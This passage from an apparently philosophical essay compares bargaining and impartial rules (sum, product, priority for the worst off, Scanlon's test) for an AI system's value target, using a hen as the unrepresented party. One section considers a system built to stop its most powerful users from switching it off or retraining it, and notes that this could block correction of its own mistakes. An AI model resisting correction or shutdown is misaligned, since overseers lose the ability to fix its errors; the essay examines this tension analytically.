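Fixing the target can't give A and B a reason to accept the floor. If they can get the exclusion deal when they sign, they will install a system that carries it out. Fixing the target helps C only if A and B have a reason to accept the floor when they sign and will later lose that reason. For example, they might depend on a company that insists on the floor, or face voters who currently care about animals. The system would then keep protecting C after that pressure ended.

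A and B will anticipate this. If they expect the pressure to last for only a tenth of the agreement's life, each loses an average of one unit over the whole period under an ordinary floor and ten under a permanent one. They would still sign if the alternative were a fight, but they would look much harder for another option.

Moehler also wants every member of a society, including new citizens and children when they come of age, to sign an actual contract with the institutions that apply his rule. A permanent target would govern people born later whether they signed or not. If refusing to sign makes no difference, it is hard to see what authority their signatures would add.

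*Amendment.* If A and B can change the target whenever they both agree, they will remove the floor. If nobody can change it, every mistake is permanent, and the designers might later discover that 20 units aren't enough to keep C out of misery, or that they overlooked some other creature that suffers.

They could instead use different rules for different parts of the target. A and B could renegotiate their own division when their strength changed, but lowering the floor would require the consent of C's trustee. C would then have a veto over lowering the floor, though it had none over the original agreement, and the designers would need a moral reason for granting it.

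A fixed floor could also become dangerous. Suppose that A and B grow stronger, so that a fight would leave them with 55 and 30 units. They would need 85 between them to match that, but the floor leaves only 80. At least one of them would do better by fighting, and keeping the peace would require lowering the floor or making fighting impossible.

To enforce the floor, the system would have to prevent A and B from switching it off, retraining it or building another one without the floor. By the earlier calculation, a floor of 20 holds only if getting around it wastes at least 20 units, so the system need not make evasion impossible. Moehler points out that external enforcement is costly. AI might make it cheaper, but somebody still has to give the system the means to resist its two most powerful users.

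A system that can resist A and B when they are wrong could also stop them from correcting its own mistakes, such as misunderstanding what counts as a unit or protecting C in a way that makes C worse off. Designers would therefore want somebody to be able to change the system, but A and B would have a strong reason to pressure whoever that was. A large body with members from many other countries would be harder to pressure than one company, but its members would have to care about C for reasons that bribes from A and B couldn't change.

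## If the result is an ethical theory, which one is it, and does that count against it?

Suppose the designers give up on a mixture. They include every being that the AI system affects in the bargain, and choose a rule under which nobody's power changes the result. The critic would call this an ethical theory, and the designers might as well agree. They would still have to say which theory it is, because several rules ignore power but differ on who should get what.

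### Three impartial ways to divide 100 units

Suppose A, B and C each have zero welfare if they get no units. Each unit adds 1 to the welfare of A or B, but adds 2 to C's in one case and 0.5 in another. The designers could maximize the sum of everyone's welfare, the product, or the welfare of the worst-off party.

| Rule | A unit is worth 2 to C | A unit is worth ½ to C |
|---|---|---|
| Largest sum | A 0, B 0, C 100 | C 0, and any split between A and B |
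| Largest product | 33.3 each | 33.3 each |
| Best for the worst off | A 40, B 40, C 20 | A 25, B 25, C 50 |

Maximizing the sum gives every unit to whoever benefits most from it. In the second case C gets nothing, just as in the exclusion deal, although the rule counts C's welfare as much as A's. So an impartial rule doesn't guarantee C anything. Maximizing the product gives each party a third in both cases, because doubling or halving C's welfare changes every product by the same factor. The third rule makes everyone's welfare equal, so C gets more units when each one does it less good.

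Maximizing the sum leads to a less extreme division if later units do less good than earlier ones. If each party's welfare is the square root of its units, and twice that for C, the sum is largest when C gets 66.7 units and the others get 16.7 each.

Moulin (2002) shows in *Cardinal Welfarism* that the three rules belong to one family. Rules in this family treat everybody alike and count any increase in welfare as an improvement. Their ranking of two outcomes doesn't depend on people whose welfare is the same in both, and it doesn't change if everyone's welfare is multiplied by the same positive number. A transfer of welfare that narrows the gap between two people and leaves the total unchanged never makes an outcome rank lower. The continuous rules that meet these conditions differ only in a single number, which sets how strongly they favour the worse off. The conditions don't determine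 this number, so somebody has to choose it. The sum is at one end of the range, and the product is further along. As the number grows without limit, the rules approach priority for the worst off, with ties broken by looking at the next worst off.

Rawls's difference principle is the most famous example of priority for the worst off, though he applied it to social institutions and to goods such as wealth, not to welfare directly.

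### What Harsanyi's theorem proves

The best-known argument for the sum is the economist John Harsanyi's, in *Cardinal Welfare, Individualistic Ethics, and Interpersonal Comparisons of Utility* (1955). Greaves's *A reconsideration of the Harsanyi-Sen-Weymark debate on utilitarianism* sets out its three premises roughly as follows.

1. The ranking of gambles by how good they are for each individual obeys the standard axioms of expected utility theory.
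2. The ranking of gambles by how good they are overall obeys the same axioms.
3. If one gamble is at least as good as another for everyone, it is at least as good overall. If it is also better for someone, it is better overall.

Harsanyi proved from these premises that the overall ranking must follow a weighted sum of individual utilities. A utility here is a number that represents how gambles rank for an individual. If 50 units for certain are exactly as good for A as an even chance of 100 units or nothing, the utility of 50 units is halfway between the utility of 100 units and the utility of nothing.

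Multiplying utilities breaks the premises, even though none of them mentions adding. Suppose A and B can either have a utility of 4 each or toss a coin that gives one of them 9 and the other 1. The toss is worth 5 to each, so by premise 3 it is better overall. But the product is 16 if they both get 4 and only 9 however the coin lands, so a designer who judges outcomes by the product would refuse the toss against the wishes of both. If the designer instead multiplies the expected utilities, the toss scores 25. It then counts as better than either of its results, which breaks premise 2.

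Some people would give up premise 2. Greaves lists the economist Peter Diamond among those who question whether the axioms should govern judgments about what is better overall. The coin toss shows why this doubt is appealing, since it gives both parties a fair chance, which neither result does by itself.

The theorem also doesn't make the weights equal. The AI system that maximised 1.79 times A's welfare plus B's meets all three premises if only A and B count. If C counts too, premise 3 requires C's weight to be above zero, but it can be as small as a millionth. Greaves accepts that Harsanyi's premises support at most a weighted sum. One can get equal weights by adding a premise of anonymity, under which it makes no difference who has which level of welfare. Harsanyi himself imagined someone choosing with an equal chance of being each member of society.

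Either way, the designers need to compare a unit of a hen's utility with a unit of a farmer's. According to *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment*, AI researchers have used Harsanyi's theorem to argue for serving humanity's combined preferences, but comparing utility between people needs a moral justification that utility theory can't supply. Comparing it between species presumably needs one even more.

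The economists Amartya Sen and John Weymark also objected that utilities derived from rankings of gambles may not measure how well someone's life is going. B's caution about gambles could make its later units count for less even if those units do B just as much good. Greaves replies that "well-being" was too vague for this question to have an answer until decision theory made it precise, and she calls the dispute "a semantic storm in a teacup". That is a fair defence of Harsanyi's choice of measure, but it doesn't change the result for the hen and the farmer.

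### A product without threats

Multiplying gains can be impartial too. In 1979 the economists Mamoru Kaneko and Kenjiro Nakamura proposed the Nash social welfare function. It multiplies everyone's gains, as Nash did, but measures them from a state that would be terrible for everyone instead of from the parties' fallbacks. If that common starting point is zero units, A, B and C get a third each, and A's army no longer affects the split.

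So "maximising the Nash product" can describe a bargain or an ethical theory, depending on the starting point. A designer could change three numbers and switch from one to the other without noticing.

Ng (1981), in *Bentham or Nash?*, objects that under this rule a tiny change for someone with very low welfare can outweigh enormous changes for others. If C's welfare rises from 0.001 to 0.002, the product doubles, enough to justify cutting A's from 100 to 51. Absolute priority for the worst off is more extreme, since it would accept the same loss for A in return for any improvement to C, however small.

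### Complaints compared one at a time

Scanlon's test is whether anyone could reasonably reject a principle. This test is impartial, but it isn't a formula. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, it compares individuals' objections one by one and doesn't let many small complaints together outweigh a large one.

Suppose a policy lowers C's welfare from 51 to 1 and raises a thousand other people from 50 to 51. Total welfare rises by 950, and the product of everyone's welfare becomes nearly eight million times larger. But C can reasonably reject the policy, because C would lose 50 units under it and each of the others would lose only one without it. However, if raising C by 0.1 would take 50 units from A, A may have the stronger objection even though A is better off.

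Objections can also concern things other than welfare. For example, a principle that assigns burdens by race is open to an objection that doesn't apply to a lottery assigning the same burdens. This makes the test hard to build into an AI system as a quantity to maximise.

C can't object to anything, so Scanlon suggests that people could offer their justifications to a trustee who represents an animal. The trustee judges whether the reasons for treating C in a certain way are good enough, and A's having an army is not a good enough reason. Unlike the trustee in Nash's calculation, this one doesn't need a veto or claim a share of the gains from peace.

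The encyclopedia reports a utilitarian objection that appealing to a trustee is too indirect. On this view, torturing a hen is wrong because of what the hen feels, whether or not somebody could justify it to her trustee. Scanlon's defenders can answer that we can't justify ourselves to animals, so our duties to them may be of a different kind from our duties to each other. Scanlon's other suggestion is to leave animals outside the part of morality his theory covers, but a designer who followed it would need a second theory for them.

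Future people are easier to include at first. Someone planning a power plant that will leak radiation in two centuries can ask whether the people living then could reasonably reject a principle that allowed it. But a large enough decision also affects who will be born. If a different decision would have produced different people, nobody alive in two centuries can complain that this one made them worse off. Scanlon's defenders may reply that they could still complain that the decision showed a lack of respect for whoever would exist. Adding up welfare avoids the difficulty, because totals can be compared even when the people differ. But Harsanyi's theorem doesn't justify adding up welfare in these cases, because it assumes a fixed population.

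### Fair to beings or fair to moral views

All these rules concern impartiality between beings. Some AI proposals, including Lloyd's, seek a fair settlement between moral views, which is a separate matter.

Suppose 90 people think hens don't matter and ten think hens matter as much as humans. Each person controls one of 100 units, and the ten give half of theirs to hens, so the hens get five. Nobody's moral view gets special treatment, and the hens do badly because few people hold the view that favours them. Now suppose the designers ignore the 90 and build a system that counts a hen's welfare on the same terms as a person's. That target is impartial between beings but favours one moral view over the other. The exclusion deal is impartial between neither beings nor views.

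A target could have both kinds of impartiality if the views, fairly combined, happened to favour treating all beings alike, but no method of combining views can guarantee that.

Combining the welfare of several beings is easy to confuse with combining several moral theories, because one can add or multiply the beings' welfare in the same way as the scores the theories give an option. *Beyond Preferences in AI Alignment* separates preferences about one's own welfare from preferences that include moral concerns, and holds that Harsanyi's theorem most naturally applies to the first kind. Mixing the two kinds has odd results. If hens are represented in the bargain and the system also counts their sympathisers' moral concern as part of the sympathisers' welfare, the hens count twice. Someone who wanted hens to suffer would also reduce the hens' share.

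A designer who defends a target as neutral between moral views has therefore said nothing yet about how it treats C.

### Which rule do people prefer?

*Intuitions of Compromise* directly compared people's support for the sum and the product. The researchers recruited adults in the United States through the crowdwork site Mechanical Turk and asked them to imagine that a health department wanted advice. Each scenario had three groups of equal size and three proposals, such as ones to shorten travel times or cut the cost of a medical visit. Participants chose the "best compromise".

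In one scenario, the proposals would save the three groups these amounts per visit:

| Proposal | Savings for the three groups | Sum | Product |
|---|---|---|---|
| One | $51, $1, $1 | 53 | 51 |
| Two | $1, $101, $101 | 203 | 10,201 |
| Three | $51, $51, $51 | 153 | 132,651 |

The second proposal has the highest sum and the third has the highest product. Four groups of 102 participants saw either a chart in which area represented the sum, a chart in which volume represented the product, both charts, or neither. When the sum and the product favoured different proposals, participants picked the one with the highest product in 54% of 216 answers without a chart and in 76% with the area chart, even though that chart was designed to make the sum look good. They picked the one with the highest sum in 11% to 18% of answers, depending on the group. Guessing would have given 33% for each.

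This is clear evidence against the sum as an account of what people find intuitive, but weaker evidence for the product. The main scenarios used only the values 1, 51 and 101, so the rules can favour different proposals only when 1, 101 and 101 competes with 51, 51 and 51. The product favours the second, which is also the equal split and the best proposal for the worst-off group. But the researchers found a similar preference for the product in scenarios with values drawn from the whole range between 1 and 101, and in cases where the product and priority for the worst off favoured different proposals.

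Participants without a chart also seem to have found the task hard. When the same proposal had both the highest sum and the highest product, they picked it in only 42% of answers.

The choice between the sum and product rules matters more in some settings than in others. The two rules disagreed in about 15% of 98,694 cases from one collection of moral dilemmas, but in only 0.7% of 12,600 cases about self-driving cars.

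*Intuitions of Compromise* also tested language models, and a 2023 version of GPT-4 did best. It favoured the product even more often than people did. But when the rules agreed in the main scenarios, it picked their shared choice reliably more often than chance in only one of the four conditions. Those models are now outdated, and the later tests by Levine and colleagues didn't compare the two rules.

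Even a much larger majority for the product wouldn't show that it is the right rule. *Moral disagreement and artificial intelligence*, by the philosopher Pamela Robinson, compares voting on morality to voting on physics. If moral truth is as hard to find as physical truth, a vote will produce a "folk morality" about as accurate as folk physics. The participants also chose between groups of people with equal power, so their answers aren't evidence of what anyone owes a hen. Popular support is still useful to designers, because people are more likely to accept a system they find fair. But if it were the only justification, C's share would have to change whenever a new survey had a different result.

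### What was the disguise hiding?

The critic's complaint is partly about honesty. The designers said they were building a compromise, and they built in a moral theory.

Robinson distinguishes between moral, compromise and epistemic solutions. She counts Rawls's veil of ignorance as a moral solution, even though it involves an agreement, because what people would accept behind the veil need not depend on what anyone actually believes. Equal thirds justified by an imaginary bargain from equal fallbacks is a moral solution for the same reason. The target that gave A 50 units, B 30 and C 20 is a moral solution for C's units and a compromise for the rest.

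Calling that whole target a compromise could do damage. In a situation nobody foresaw, an AI system that treats the floor as something A and B traded for may drop it once neither of them has any use for it, whereas a system that treats the floor as protection for C has a reason to keep it. A might also feel cheated on learning that the "mutually beneficial" terms left it with ten units fewer than the exclusion deal. The designers can fix both problems by describing the target accurately, without reallocating any units.

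The designers also couldn't have avoided moral choices by sticking to compromise. In Robinson's example, people disagree about whether to make seat belts compulsory, and an AI system settles on a small fine. The system then relies on the claim that compromise is the right way to handle such disagreements, which people may also dispute. The designers eventually have to assume something contested. Robinson also sets aside the question of who counts, so her distinction doesn't settle C's standing.

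Robinson proposes choosing between designs by *moral risk*, the chance of making a moral mistake and how much would be lost. This doesn't automatically favour C. A floor of 20 for C takes ten units each from A and B. If a unit does everyone the same amount of good, and the designers think there is a 10% chance that C's welfare matters, they give up 20 units of welfare for an expected gain of two. The floor breaks even if those units would lift C out of misery and so do C ten times as much good. Designers who think C's suffering could be severe therefore have a good argument for the floor.

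### Imposing a doctrine on people who reject it

Gabriel has a more serious worry than dishonesty, which is that building a moral theory into a powerful technology could lead to domination. Even someone who had found the true theory couldn't expect to persuade everyone else by evidence and reasoning, so building it in would mean imposing it on them. He thinks the main task is to find fair principles that people can endorse despite their different moral beliefs, rather than to identify the true theory and build it into machines.

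This counts heavily against choosing the sum, or any other complete theory, as the target. Someone who thinks that parents should favour their own children, or that promises matter apart from their consequences, would have to live under a system while disagreeing with almost everything it did.

This objection is much weaker against a single moral premise than against a whole ethical theory. A utilitarian, a follower of Scanlon and a religious believer could all accept a ban on torturing animals, each for different reasons. Gabriel makes a similar point about human rights, which people from many traditions support on different grounds. *Artificial Minds, Human Disagreement* extends the idea to AI systems that may or may not be conscious. People might agree on certain policies for these systems while disagreeing about whether they feel anything. Designers would have to state the premise openly,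 since nobody can endorse a principle hidden inside a bargaining formula.

On human rights, Gabriel finds wide support for duties not to harm people and considerably less for duties to provide them with things. If the same is true of animals, people will agree more easily on a ban on cruelty than on a reserved share of 20 units. Agreement on words can also hide disagreement about what they mean. Gabriel cites a review of 84 documents on AI ethics that found them converging on principles such as fairness and avoiding harm, but differing over what the principles meant and to whom they applied. Similarly, nearly everyone opposes "unnecessary" suffering, but some of them consider suffering necessary if it keeps eggs cheap.

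Gabriel's worry also isn't an objection to moral premises as such, since his own starting point, that people are free and equal, is one. *A Matter of Principle?* (Gabriel 2025) treats alignment as the fair treatment of claims. In an essay on justice and AI, Gabriel argues that some uses of the technology require both public justification and particular attention to "the worst-off members of society", though whether animals such as hens count as members is a separate question.

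Even a modest floor for C overrules B if B thinks hens are machines. But leaving out the floor overrules the people who think hens matter, and it leaves the hens' treatment to A and B's convenience. A and B's power may explain why they would settle on this, but the designers are still choosing to build the system that carries it out. The designers could cite that power as an excuse for their choice, but not if they could have included the floor and still kept the peace.
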